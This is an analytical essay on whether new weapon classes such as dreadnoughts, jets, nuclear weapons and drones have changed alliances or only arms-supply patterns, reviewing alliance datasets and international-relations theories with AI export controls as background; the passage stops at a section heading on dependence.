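# Do new weapons change alliances and the arms trade? The historical record and its bearing on AI export controls

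## What alliances and arms export patterns are, and what would count as change

A military alliance is a formal agreement between states on military cooperation, such as a promise to defend each other, to stay neutral in each other's wars or to consult in a crisis. States also sell each other weapons, and they tend to sell to their friends, so alliances and arms sales overlap. A new kind of weapon, such as the jet fighter or the armed drone, can change either. Writers on security often say that new weapons change who sells arms to whom but seldom change who is allied with whom. This has some practical importance now that governments require licences to export advanced AI chips and some AI models, because those rules affect allies as well as rivals. Losing an ally over a refused licence would be much worse than losing a customer to another supplier.

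### Alliances and alignments

In everyday speech, an ally is any friendly country. Scholars try to be stricter but don't agree on a definition. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, counts more than 30 definitions of "alliance" in the literature. Some include any security cooperation, formal or not. Others, like political scientist Glenn Snyder's, require a formal association of states that covers the use of force against outsiders. The narrower usage is easier to apply because a treaty has a date and a text. Poast and Dancy (2026), in *Alliance treaties*, also treat the written form as central to a formal alliance. In the Franco-Russian alliance of the 1890s, a textbook example, each side promised to help the other if Germany attacked it.

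Alignment is a looser term than alliance and describes which states a government sides with in practice, with or without a treaty. The United States and Israel are plainly aligned, but Brett Ashley Leeds, a political scientist who maintains one of the main alliance datasets, noted in a 2024 explainer for Good Authority that the United States has no defence pact with Israel, Saudi Arabia or Taiwan. She uses "defence pact" to mean an alliance whose members must use force if necessary to protect each other from attack.

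Alliance structure means the list of members plus the terms they agree on, including who commands, who hosts bases, who must consult whom and who does which job. NATO's structure, for example, includes its 32 members, a joint command under an American general, and the American bases in Germany and Italy.

Two research projects have compiled data on alliance treaties. Correlates of War's *Formal Alliances (v4.1)* covers 1816 to 2012 and classes each alliance by its strongest promise. Defence pacts rank highest, followed by neutrality and non-aggression pacts, then ententes, which oblige members only to consult. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP), which Leeds maintains, covers 1815 to 2018. Its coders record promises of defence, offence, neutrality, non-aggression and consultation separately, as listed by the Quality of Government Institute (QoG) in Gothenburg, so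 one treaty can carry several. They also read treaties strictly. For example, QoG's note on the neutrality variable says that a general promise not to join a coalition against the partner does not qualify.

Most alliances in the ATOP data are unlike NATO. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026), an essay by a scholar who builds software for such data, reports that 86 per cent of the alliances in version 5.1 have just two members. About 35 per cent include a defence pledge, while 56 per cent include a promise of non-aggression, which states often exchange because they distrust each other. Russia has joined 157 alliances since 1815, and one of the latest is a 2018 non-aggression pledge with Belize. Russia and the United States have counted as allies since 1992, also because of a non-aggression pledge. The same data show no alliance of any kind between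 the United States and Israel as of 1991, and no defence pledge between Russia and China. So a new entry may mean very little, and states can be very close without having one. A treaty also stays in the data until somebody formally ends it, even if both sides have stopped believing in it.

### Arms export patterns

An arms export pattern is who supplies weapons to whom, how concentrated the supply is, and what conditions come with a sale. The standard source is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose database goes back to 1950. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures, for 2021–25. The United States made 42 per cent of the world's exports of major arms, and the top five suppliers together made 70 per cent. Russia's share fell to 6.8 per cent, from 21 per cent in the previous five years.

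These percentages measure the military resources that change hands, not the money paid for them. Governments define arms and report sales in different ways, which, SIPRI warns, limits the use of official sales figures. SIPRI therefore uses its own unit, the trend-indicator value. According to its *Sources and methods*, researchers start from the known production costs of a core set of weapons and value other weapons by comparing size, performance, electronics and year of production. A used weapon counts for 40 per cent of a new one, or 66 per cent if the supplier has substantially refurbished it. In 2025 the United States delivered six new F-15 fighters to Qatar, valued at 75 million units each, for a total of 450 million. France delivered four used Rafale fighters to Croatia. A new Rafale is worth 55 million units and a used one 22 million, so that delivery came to 88 million. A weapon counts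 the same whether it is sold at full price, discounted or given away. That suits the present question, since a supplier may give weapons away to gain influence.

The conditions of a sale are harder to see. The database does not record whether the buyer needs the supplier's permission to resell a weapon, or how soon an aircraft would stop flying without the supplier's spare parts. It also omits repair services, ammunition and transfers of technology. Researchers have to look for this information in contracts and case histories.

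A country can have a defence pact with one state and buy more of its arms from another. Leeds lists Pakistan among the countries with which the United States has a defence pact. In 2021–25, according to George and colleagues, Pakistan took 80 per cent of its imported major arms from China, and the United States was not among its three largest suppliers. Poland, a NATO member, bought slightly more from South Korea (47 per cent) than from the United States (44 per cent), and nobody takes this as a sign that Poland has left NATO.

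### Three levels of change

Suppose a small state, Marra, has a defence treaty with a large one, Tolland, and buys nearly all its aircraft there. Someone invents a long-range armed drone. Marra asks Tolland for some, Tolland refuses, and Marra turns to Tolland's rival, Veria. Any of the following could happen next.

1. Level 1 is a change of suppliers. Marra flies Verian drones, and the treaty, the bases and the war plans stay as they were.
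2. Level 2 is a change of terms inside an alliance. Tolland fears that Verian technicians will see its radar data, so it cuts Marra off from the shared air-defence network and brings a squadron home. It would still fight for Marra.
3. Level 3 is an alliance formed, ended or emptied of effect. Marra withdraws from the treaty, or signs a defence pact with Veria. It is also level 3 if the treaty stays in force on paper while Tolland announces that it will no longer come to Marra's aid.

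A state need not move through these levels in order. Tolland might willingly sell the drones and ask for a new base in return, which would change the terms of the alliance but not the supplier. The scheme also leaves out one kind of case. Marra might start to vote with Veria and train with its army, but sign nothing and continue to honor its old treaty. Its alignment would have shifted, perhaps a good deal, but no alliance would have begun or ended. It seems best to report such cases as shifts in alignment and not count them at level 3.

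The claim under test is that new weapons seldom cause change at level 3. A "new weapon" is a new class of weapon, not more units of an existing one. It "causes" a change if, without it, the alliance would not have begun, ended or lost its effect at about that time. The claim is consistent with any number of lost contracts and quarrels over bases. Much of the disagreement on this subject seems to arise because people have different levels in mind, so one cites a cancelled fighter order and another cites a treaty that survived it.

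### Telling a weapon's effect from a threat's

The simplest test of whether a weapon changed an alliance or a pattern of arms sales is the order of events. France and Russia exchanged their defence pledge in December 1893, by ATOP's dating, and Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906, so the dreadnought did not cause that alliance. Dates need some care, though, because governments hear of weapons before they enter service and may act early. With arms sales the error runs the other way, because SIPRI records deliveries. *Exploring Dependence Structures in the International Arms Trade Network* (Lebacher and Kauermann, 2018) puts the average gap between order and delivery at roughly two years, so a state's switch to a new supplier may not appear in the figures until well after its decision.

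An alliance that forms after a new weapon appears was not necessarily caused by it, either. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after the war in Ukraine had made drones famous, but Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 is enough to explain both decisions. The next test is therefore whether a change in threat explains the new alliance equally well. This is hard to judge because a weapon can be part of the threat. A hostile neighbour with bombers is more frightening than one without. Still, one can try to separate the invention, which is open to many states, from a particular neighbour's decision to build it in large numbers and aim it at another state.

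Comparing states helps separate the effect of a new weapon from the effect of a new threat. A new class of weapon often reaches many countries within a few years, but those countries face different enemies. If they changed allies regardless of the threat they faced, the weapon looks like the cause, whereas if only the states with a newly dangerous neighbour did so, the cause looks like the neighbour. Good comparisons are hard to find, since states with different enemies usually differ in wealth and geography as well.

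These tests miss cases in which a weapon has held an alliance together. Leeds observes that countries that can depend on the American nuclear deterrent do not need their own nuclear forces. If that dependence kept an ally from leaving, the record for those years would show no change, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the weapon had no effect.

### Four weapons, and what "seldom" requires

The cases here are dreadnoughts, jet fighters, nuclear weapons and drones. HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906 had steam turbines and a main battery made up entirely of large guns, and it made every older battleship second-rate. Jet fighters entered service in Germany and Britain in 1944 and later became one of the most prized items in the arms trade. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and used two against Japan the next month. Militaries had flown unmanned aircraft for decades before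 American forces first fired missiles from one in combat, over Afghanistan in 2001. Chinese and Turkish makers later sold armed models widely.

The datasets cover these four weapons unevenly. SIPRI's data start in 1950, too late for dreadnoughts, and cover only conventional arms, which excludes nuclear warheads. They cover fighters best. SIPRI counts only drones with a loaded weight of at least 150 kilograms and classes one-way attack drones as missiles, so the small quadcopters that both sides use in Ukraine do not appear. The treaty data go back far enough but end too soon. Lebacher and Kauermann, who combined SIPRI's figures with those of Correlates of War, had to assume that no alliance changed between 2012 and 2015, but drones spread mostly after 2012.

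"Seldom" describes a rate, so it needs a denominator. Suppose a weapon reaches 40 states and two of them change allies because of it. That is one case out of one if we count weapons, but two out of 40, or 5 per cent, if we count states. Both counts are accurate, yet they suggest opposite answers. A fair count would also need a baseline, because alliances may rarely change in any given year, with or without a new weapon.

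Four cases cannot settle a rate in any event. Let *p* be the true share of new weapons that cause a level 3 change. If somebody drew four weapons at random, the chance that none of them had caused one would be (1 − *p*)⁴. To find the highest *p* that four blanks leave standing at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Even if none of the four cases showed a level 3 change, that result would be compatible with as many as about half of all new weapons creating or ending an alliance. One positive case among the four would raise that upper limit to about 75 per cent. Lowering it to 10 per cent would take 29 randomly chosen cases without a single positive.

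The four cases were also chosen because they are famous, not at random. If they are famous partly because of political upheaval, they should show more alliance change than the average weapon, and finding none would support the claim more strongly than the formula allows. If they are famous because of their engineering or their use in battle, the bias could go either way. The cases also overlap, since jets and nuclear weapons arrived within about a year of each other and spread through the same Cold War alliances. Four histories can refute "never", show the steps by which a weapon did or did not change an alliance, and indicate which of the three levels changed.

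A larger count would help, but scholars came late to the subject. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that AI could make it harder for allies to fight and decide together. He also remarked that much research on alliances had overlooked specific technologies, except nuclear weapons. That is less true now. A 2023 essay by Kaufmann, Hedgecock and colleagues discusses how new technology in alliance doctrine can make members fear abandonment by their partners or entrapment in their partners' wars. Kostyuk's *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity* (2024) uses data for 2000–18 to show that states with military cyber forces help allies without them to start their own. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) treats the alliance as a framework for members to develop military technology together.

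Most of this work concerns level 2, the terms on which existing allies cooperate. Kostyuk's finding is about how the alliance affects the technology, rather than the reverse. None of the three studies is designed to count how often a new weapon has created or ended an alliance. Such a count would need a list of major new weapons since 1815, chosen regardless of fame, and a list of the alliances that began or ended in the years after each. ATOP could supply the alliance data up to 2018.

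## The view that alliances follow threats, whatever the weapon

Without a full count of weapons and alliances, the claim that weapons seldom change alliances has to rest on a theory of why states ally. The usual theory is that they ally against danger. Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, said in a Fletcher Security Review interview, *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), that "states formed alliances to counter what they regarded as the greatest threat". If so, a new weapon matters to an alliance only to the extent that it changes which states fear each other. An essay from the Hoover Institution is blunter: "Technology is just a tool, not a game changer."

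Three other scholars supply the rest of the case. Keir Lieber argues that states' political aims determine how they use weapons, Glenn Snyder explains why allies stay together despite their quarrels, and Raymond Kuo finds that states copy each other's treaties. None of the four set out to explain how weapons affect alliances, so the case combines answers to somewhat different questions.

### What makes a state threatening

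Walt studied under Kenneth Waltz, who held that states balance against power, combining against whichever state grows too strong. The Cold War puzzled Walt because the United States was the strongest country in the world, yet Britain, France, West Germany and Japan were its allies, while the weaker Soviet Union had mostly weak partners. If states feared power alone, they would have combined against the United States.

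His answer, balance-of-threat theory, is that governments look at four things:

- power, meaning a state's overall resources
- proximity, since a strong neighbour is more worrying than a strong state overseas
- offensive capability, meaning forces suited to conquest
- perceived intentions, especially a wish to overturn the existing order

The Soviet Union had less power than the United States, but it was close to Western Europe and Japan, had an army suited to conquest and professed an aggressive ideology. Walt explains Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO similarly. Russia is weaker than the Soviet Union was, but it looked more dangerous and more willing to take risks.

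In this scheme, a new weapon directly changes only offensive capability. General technical skill adds to a state's power, but one class of weapon rarely changes that by much. A better fighter aircraft doesn't change a country's distance from its neighbours or its leaders' ambitions. Even a big change in weapons may therefore produce only a small change in threat.

Walt thinks the theory has held up well, though he adds that he is probably not the most objective judge. The theory is weakest on perceived intentions, because a scholar who already knows that two states allied can nearly always find something that frightened them. A fair test therefore needs evidence, dating from before the treaty, that the states were afraid.

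### Lieber on political aims

In *War and the Engineers*, Lieber argues that a weapon's design has very little effect on what governments do with it. The book is about war, not alliances, and it disputes the theory, which Van Evera defends, that war is more likely when conquest is easy. According to Pavelec's (2009) review, Lieber compared two inventions that should help attackers by making armies more mobile, railways and tanks, with two that should help defenders through firepower, the small arms of the First World War era and nuclear weapons. He examined their military and political results and found that neither kind had pushed states into war or kept them out of it. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, had already concluded that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war".

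The outbreak of war in 1914 illustrates the argument. Machine guns, repeating rifles and accurate artillery had made attacking very deadly. *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (Lieber 2007) uses newer historical work to argue that German leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody, but provoked it anyway because they wanted to dominate the continent. On an older account, Europe's generals were too willing to fight because they overlooked the danger of attacking and expected quick victories.

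An anonymous reader's notes on that article, *The New History of World War I and What it Means* (2021), give some of the evidence. The elder Moltke, who had led the Prussian army to victory over France, thought it very unlikely that any country would win so quickly again. German planners chose not to invade the Netherlands because a neutral neighbour would keep trade open in a long war. Some of the officers who best understood how long a war might last were among the most eager to start one.

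This reading of 1914 has its critics. The political scientist Jack Snyder (not Glenn Snyder) replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*, an exchange published in *International Security* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). In *The Great War and Its Historiography*, Showalter (2006) agrees that historians generally hold Germany mainly responsible. But he writes that no state believed it could withstand a first strike, which made governments in several capitals less willing to conciliate. If he is right, beliefs about what modern armies could do played some part in the decision to go to war.

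Damon Coletta, reviewing *War and the Engineers* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, also objects that Lieber counts equipment as technology but leaves out doctrine and organisation, partly because equipment is easier to measure. Coletta contrasts this with research on how the German army reorganised and experimented for years between the wars before its tanks broke through in France in 1940. A weapon may matter little until an army has learned to use it.

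If, as Lieber concludes, governments go to war for political reasons and fight with whatever weapons they have, they presumably choose their allies for political reasons too. That seems plausible, but Lieber's study is about how wars start and does not test it.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies often fall out over weapons without ending the alliance. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) explains this through two fears. States fear abandonment, in which an ally fails to keep its promise, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a war over interests they don't share. Relieving one fear tends to worsen the other. A state that worries about abandonment can promise firmer support, but its ally may then become more reckless, and the state also gives up some bargaining power.

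Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before 1914, had this problem. In Snyder's account, Grey could see that closer ties with France and Russia were making Germany feel encircled, but he did little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to conciliate Germany.

These fears are stronger when there are several great powers, because an unhappy ally can go elsewhere. During the Cold War there were only two. Western Europe needed American protection, and the United States could not let the Soviet Union have Western Europe. Neither side was likely to leave, so both could keep arguing, and Snyder thought this was a major reason why NATO's disputes dragged on in the early 1980s. On this account, a quarrel over a weapon can last for years at level 2, the terms of the alliance, without much danger of a level 3 break.

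A footnote in the same article fits this view less well, though Snyder's work otherwise supports it. His model assumes that once a war begins there is no time to form a defensive alliance. He says this has been true only since about 1870, and that when war moved more slowly, states had much less need to ally in peacetime. Faster war thus gave states a reason to sign treaties that they might otherwise have left until the fighting started. Railways, presumably much of the cause, are not weapons, and the speed of war doesn't determine whom a state chooses as an ally, but military technology still helped to create alliances in this case.

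### Why so many treaties look alike

Raymond Kuo, in *Following the Leader*, finds that in any given year 75 per cent of states follow the same alliance strategy, meaning the same package of promises, institutions and purposes. Treaties would differ much more if each state designed its alliances around its own enemies and weapons. The shared strategy comes from the main alliance of the great power that won the last major war. Allies of that power's allies copy it because they want a guarantee as good as anyone else's, and more distant states copy it for status.

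Some states copied treaty terms that suited them very poorly. In 1950 the Arab League's seven members copied NATO's mutual-defence clause, and they later copied its joint command, though they lacked the forces and the trust to make either work. Colombia and Ecuador signed a pact in 1864 that specified how many naval forces each would send, but neither had a functioning navy, so it is hard to argue that weapons shaped the treaty.

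Kuo's data also show that the usual form of alliance changed around major wars. In the decades after 1815, 81 per cent of alliances had a formal coordinating body, but none did between the Franco-Prussian War and 1907. The share rose from 9 per cent in 1946 to 91 per cent in 1948.

That last jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kuo counts pairs of allied states. A pact with 20 members counts 190 times and a pact with two counts once, so a single large treaty can make it seem that most of the world has changed its mind. The jump came before NATO was founded in 1949 and was probably due in large part to the 1947 Rio Pact between the United States and Latin American countries. Jets and nuclear weapons also arrived at the end of the same war, so the post-1945 change cannot by itself show that the war caused it rather than the weapons. The earlier changes of fashion are better evidence,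 because they followed wars fought with quite different weapons.

Kuo does describe one episode in which weapons did not substitute for a stronger alliance commitment. In the 1950s the regional members of SEATO and CENTO, two American-backed pacts in South-East Asia and the Middle East, wanted commitments like NATO's. Washington offered arms, money and training, in some cases more than European allies received, but the members still doubted the American commitment.

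This concerns the terms of alliances more than their membership, since a state can copy NATO's wording in a treaty with any partner. Kuo also rejects common threats as the reason treaties look alike, which is in some tension with Walt's argument. Both can be right if states choose allies in response to threats but follow fashion when they design the treaties.

### The argument, premise by premise

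Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. States form and keep alliances in answer to threats.
2. Threats change slowly, and for political reasons.
3. Rivals soon copy a new weapon, so any advantage from it is brief.
4. Therefore new weapons rarely change alliances.

Threats plainly explain some famous alliances, but Edry, Johnson and Leeds (2021) report in *Threats at Home and Abroad* that earlier research has struggled to find a consistent link between external threats and new alliances. They suggest that researchers overlooked threats from inside states. If they are right, danger still drives alliances, but some of it comes from rebels rather than a rival's arsenal.

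Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) gives the premise better support. Over five centuries, European states often combined against a dominant power on the continent. They combined against the leading sea power much less often, and more of them allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers wanted markets more than other great powers' territory. Walt would expect this pattern, and it suggests that having the world's best warships does not by itself lead other states to ally against their owner. The premise fits defence pacts better than non-aggression pacts between distrustful neighbours.

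The claim that threats change slowly looks wrong. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, after decades or more of neutrality. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 brought together a coalition of more than 30 countries, though not a treaty alliance. But the argument only needs threats to change for political reasons, and in both cases they did. China is a harder case because Walt attributes its neighbours' alarm partly to its behaviour and partly to its growing power, which includes new weapons.

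Rival states copy each other's militaries. Showalter describes how armed forces grew enormously after 1905 and became very alike, as each state watched the others obsessively for innovations to copy. The Hoover Institution essay makes the same point about an earlier revolution in weapons, which spread around the world and ended in stalemate. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since only nine states have them more than eighty years after the first test. Coletta's point about doctrine also applies, because an army can buy a rival's equipment faster than it can learn the rival's methods.

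Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because a weapon can change the balance of power between allies without changing the threat they face. Johnson and Joiner, in *Power changes, alliance credibility, and extended deterrence*, argue that alliances become vulnerable to violation when their members' power has changed a lot since the alliance was signed. A weapon that only one ally can afford might cause such a change.

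### When the weapon is the threat

Sometimes a weapon creates a threat or brings a distant one near. Take Marra again, the small state with a treaty with Tolland. Suppose that Veria, 3,000 kilometres away, has always been hostile to Marra but unable to reach it. Veria then builds a missile with a range of 4,000 kilometres. Its intentions have not changed, but Marra is now in danger and signs a defence pact with a fourth state. The missile has changed two of Walt's four parts of threat, by adding to Veria's offensive capability and removing much of the protection that distance gave Marra.

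Defenders of the view can reply that states are not alarmed when a friendly state has the same weapon. Marra never minded that Tolland had the same missile. Belgium has lived within range of French nuclear weapons for decades and has not looked for an ally against France. During the Cold War, either superpower could have destroyed West Germany, which allied with the United States against the Soviet Union.

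This reply is right that a missile alone does not produce an alliance. But Veria's hostility had not produced one either in the years before the missile, so both the weapon and the hostility were causes of the pact. The reply does establish that new weapons should change alliances only among states with some reason to fear each other. How often that happens depends on how often a weapon exposes a state to an enemy it could previously ignore, which we can learn only from the historical cases.

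A weapon might also remove a threat. Waltz and the political scientist Robert Jervis believed that nuclear weapons protect their owners from conquest because nobody would risk the retaliation. If they were right, a state with its own bomb has less need of allies. John Mearsheimer and Lieber think that nuclear weapons did little to change the competition between states. Scholars who broadly share Walt's outlook therefore disagree about nuclear weapons, the weapons that matter most here, and Walt says he is torn.

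### What the view predicts

A state that changed allies because of a new weapon, while the threats it faced stayed the same, would be evidence against this view, provided those threats were judged by what its leaders said and did beforehand. One such case would disprove the claim that alliances follow threats whatever the weapon, but not the weaker claim that new weapons seldom change alliances.

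| Weapon | What should have happened | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | Britain chose its partners according to Germany's conduct and closeness, and worried little about similar ships in friendly navies | Britain, or another state, realigned because of the new ships without any growth in hostility |
| Jet fighters | States bought mainly from existing friends, and a refusal cost the supplier a sale at most | A state changed allies to get fighters while its enemies stayed the same |
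| Nuclear weapons | Allies argued over control and basing but stayed together while they shared an enemy | An alliance broke up over nuclear weapons, or a state left once it had its own, while the enemy remained |
| Drones | Refused buyers went to other suppliers and kept their treaties | A refused buyer left its alliance, or joined the new supplier's, with no new threat to explain it |

Some of these tests are harder to pass than others. Kuo finds that outside the eras of loose, short-lived pacts, such as 1873–94 and 1919–38, only about 4 per cent of alliances collapsed. Jets, nuclear weapons and drones all spread in more stable times, so even if no alliances broke, that would be weak evidence that weapons don't matter. Snyder's reasoning implies that dreadnoughts had a better chance of changing alliances, because before 1914 there were several great powers to ally with. Drones may have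 a better chance than jets did if Walt is right that the world is again multipolar, though lopsided.

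## The view that new weapons change alliances through cost, credibility and dependence

A new weapon might change alliances without first changing the threats states face. It might make defense so expensive that a state can no longer afford to defend itself alone and needs new allies. It might also raise doubts about an ally's promises, change how quickly states expect a war to be decided, or make a state rely on another's technology. No single scholar defends all of these arguments, and for nuclear weapons the arguments from cost and credibility lead to opposite conclusions.

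### Cost: adopt, counter, ally or stay out

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out the best-known version of the cost argument, adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, a state needs money and organisational change to adopt a military innovation. The amount of money depends mostly on the unit price and on whether civilian industry already uses the same technology. The organisational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a force sees as its main job or threatens the standing of the officers who run it.

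Aircraft carriers demand a lot of both money and organisational change. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first used its aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships its admirals knew. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and made the carrier a floating airfield. The Soviet Union had the money and tried for decades without success. Suicide bombing, which Horowitz also studies, is cheap, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it. He attributes this to how hard it is for an established organisation to change its methods.

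Horowitz lists four ways a state can respond to an innovation: adopt it, offset or counter it, form an alliance, or move towards neutrality. Most countries have countered the aircraft carrier with submarines and anti-ship missiles. According to passages from Horowitz's book quoted in Albert Chavez's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, many states that could have built nuclear weapons sided with the United States instead, accepting alliance obligations rather than spending the money.

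Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, compares the two ways a government can make its country safer. Building arms takes resources from the rest of the economy, while gaining an ally means giving up interests that conflict with the ally's. Both provoke opposition at home, and a government picks whichever does it less political damage.

Suppose a state has two rivals, one with six warships and one with four. It needs ten ships to match them both and has a budget of 20. At a price of 2 per ship, it can buy all ten and do without an ally. Then a better type of ship appears at a price of 3. The state can now buy only six, enough to match the larger rival. It must either settle with the smaller one or find an ally to provide the other four ships.

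It could also raise its budget to 30, and here Morrow's comparison comes in. Let *n* be the number of ships needed, *p* the price, *B* the budget, and *C* the cost of the concessions an ally would demand, measured for simplicity in the same units as money. Leaving aside a settlement with the rival, the state prefers an ally when

*C* < *np* − *B*

If the weapon's price is 3, the right-hand side is 10, so the state will accept concessions worth 7 to it but not concessions worth 15. If the price is 4, the right-hand side is 20, and the state will accept both. A state should therefore be willing to give up more for an ally when the weapon is more expensive.

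The rivals have to pay the new price as well, and the example assumes that they find the money to keep six and four ships. If their budgets stay at 12 and 8, they can afford only four ships and two, and our state's six are enough. A higher price therefore pushes a state towards allies only if it hits that state harder than its rivals. This can happen because a rival is richer, or because the new weapon makes the state's large existing stock obsolete. According to Chavez's review, Horowitz thinks the dreadnought helped Germany gain on Britain in this second way, since Germany had no great fleet of older ships to replace.

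By the same reasoning, falling prices should loosen alliances. Suppose the state found its ally when a ship cost 3, and the price then drops to 1. If the rivals still have ten ships between them, the state can match them with half its budget. It may leave the alliance or, perhaps more likely, stay and concede less. But if the rivals keep spending 18 and 12, they will have 30 ships to its 20, and it will need an ally more than before. Cheaper weapons help a state stand alone mainly when a few are enough, however many the enemy has.

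It is hard to predict whether a price will rise or fall. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz describes two possible futures for military AI. If it grows out of commercial products, many countries will have it soon and being first will bring little lasting advantage. If it needs secret military research, or computing power that only the richest countries can buy, the leaders will keep their advantage for longer. If the cost argument is right, the second future would give weaker states more reason to look for a patron.

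In Morrow's main historical case, Austria and France did not ally in the 1860s, though both had reason to fear Prussia. Theories based on the balance of power or on the strength of the offensive imply that they should have. Morrow argues that arming separately was politically easier for each of them. An alliance faced obvious difficulties, among them Venetia, which Austria held until 1866 and which France's Italian friends wanted. So even a state that is short of arms and has a plausible partner with the same enemy may decline an alliance.

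### Credibility: would a state risk its own cities?

Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, and Charles de Gaulle, France's president from 1959 to 1969, argued that nuclear weapons undermine alliances. A great power that defended an ally used to risk its army, but against an enemy with nuclear weapons it risks its own cities, and no government will sacrifice those for another country. Because the enemy and the ally both know this, the ally should build its own nuclear force. A country's threat to retaliate for its own destruction is easier to believe than a threat to retaliate for an ally's. In 1961 de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

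On this view, a new weapon begins to strain an alliance when the enemy can use it against the protector, which may be years after its invention. While only the United States could deliver a nuclear attack across an ocean, its promise to defend Europe carried little risk and was easy to believe. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing Gallois's book, highlighted his point that defence pacts were in jeopardy because American territory had become vulnerable. A Cold War essay, *The Crisis of the Western Alliance*, likewise blamed NATO's decline on the change from an American nuclear monopoly to a mutual threat.

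The weak step in this argument is the assumption that a doubtful promise is worthless. Suppose an attacker would gain 5 by seizing the ally and lose 200 in a nuclear war. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 5/200, or 2.5 per cent. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, made a similar point when he said that 5 per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. If he was right, the promise can keep deterring the enemy even while the allies who depend on it complain constantly. We would then expect long disputes about who controls the weapons (level 2) rather than a broken treaty.

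In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) agreed with de Gaulle that nuclear weapons make alliances obsolete, but only "at the strategic level". His reason, though, was that combining nuclear forces is different from combining armies. Two armies are stronger than one, but two medium-sized nuclear forces do not make a large one, because the quality of warheads, delivery vehicles and command systems matters more than numbers. Several governments also cannot share a decision that might be suicidal for all of them. Middle powers therefore cannot become great powers by combining their forces, and a superpower gains little strength from its allies. Waltz wrote that the Europeans could not protect the United States, even though it might be able to protect them.

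Waltz's claim differs from Gallois's because he was describing an alliance in which one side protects the other, and such an alliance can last. His figures reflect the size of the superpowers as well as their weapons. In 1978 the United States paid about 60 per cent of NATO's military spending, and the Soviet Union over 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's. A superpower that rich would have needed its allies less whatever weapons it had.

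The historical record partly supports both sides. *Discounting the free ride*, a study of the early Cold War, finds that Britain, China and France all discounted the protection a superpower could offer and built their own nuclear forces, as Gallois would have advised. West Germany and Japan did not, which fits Horowitz's account of states accepting protection to avoid the expense. Cost alone can't explain the difference, since China was much poorer than West Germany or Japan. Having a bomb also did not mean leaving the alliance. Britain stayed fully in NATO, and France remained in the treaty after withdrawing from the integrated command in 1966.

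### Offence and defence: who gets dragged in, and who waits

Weapons might also affect how closely allies commit to each other. Waltz argued that when there are several great powers, states are prone to two opposite mistakes. They may follow a reckless ally into war because they could not survive its defeat, or they may leave the fighting to others. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call the first mistake chain-ganging and the second buck-passing, and try to predict which will occur.

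Whether states commit to an ally early or wait depends on whether their leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. If they think attackers do, they fear an ally may be beaten within weeks, before help can arrive, so they commit early and unconditionally. If they think defenders do, they expect the ally to hold out alone and the aggressor to wear itself down, so waiting seems safe.

Before 1914 most leaders expected short wars. A French attaché in Berlin, cited by Christensen and Snyder, reported in 1910 that the first battles would probably decide the campaign by the twentieth or thirtieth day after mobilisation. Two years later the French leader Raymond Poincaré told Russia's ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". In August 1914 Russia attacked East Prussia before it was ready, to draw German troops away from France. By 1939 the leaders had lived through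 trench warfare and expected another slow war, although France fell in six weeks the next summer. Stalin said that the Soviet Union would not fight for other countries' benefit, then made a pact with Hitler.

But leaders badly misjudged the weapons. Christensen and Snyder call the beliefs of both periods "almost exactly wrong", since defenders had the advantage in 1914 and attackers had a much better chance in the late 1930s. They suggest that people had learned too much from the previous war, and that before 1914 soldiers who favored offensives had escaped civilian control. If alliances had responded to what the weapons could really do, European states should have hesitated in 1914 and made firm commitments in 1939, but they did the opposite. New weapons therefore explain rather little about how these allies behaved, because the beliefs the allies acted on came largely from old wars.

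Scholars disagree even about what leaders believed. Lieber thinks German leaders expected a long war in 1914. Morrow doubts that there is a single balance between offence and defence, because the same weapon may help a state against one opponent but not another. He accepts the idea for the sake of argument, and infers that leaders believed in the offensive if they adopted offensive war plans. That inference is risky because, as Waltz points out, France had to attack if it wanted Alsace-Lorraine back, whatever it thought of the odds.

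Dominic Tierney's *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) objects that allies did not drag each other into the First World War. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they were explaining why the war spread across Europe, not why it began. Their reply narrows the claim to how firmly allies keep their commitments, which is mostly a level 2 matter. The 1930s come closer to level 3. France and the Soviet Union signed a mutual-assistance treaty in 1935 but never added the joint military plans that would have made it effective.

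The theory also has a limit that matters for jets and nuclear weapons. When there are only two great powers, neither depends on its allies for survival, so neither should follow them blindly. Nor can either expect another state to stop its rival.

### Dependence: hubs, data and the pace of war

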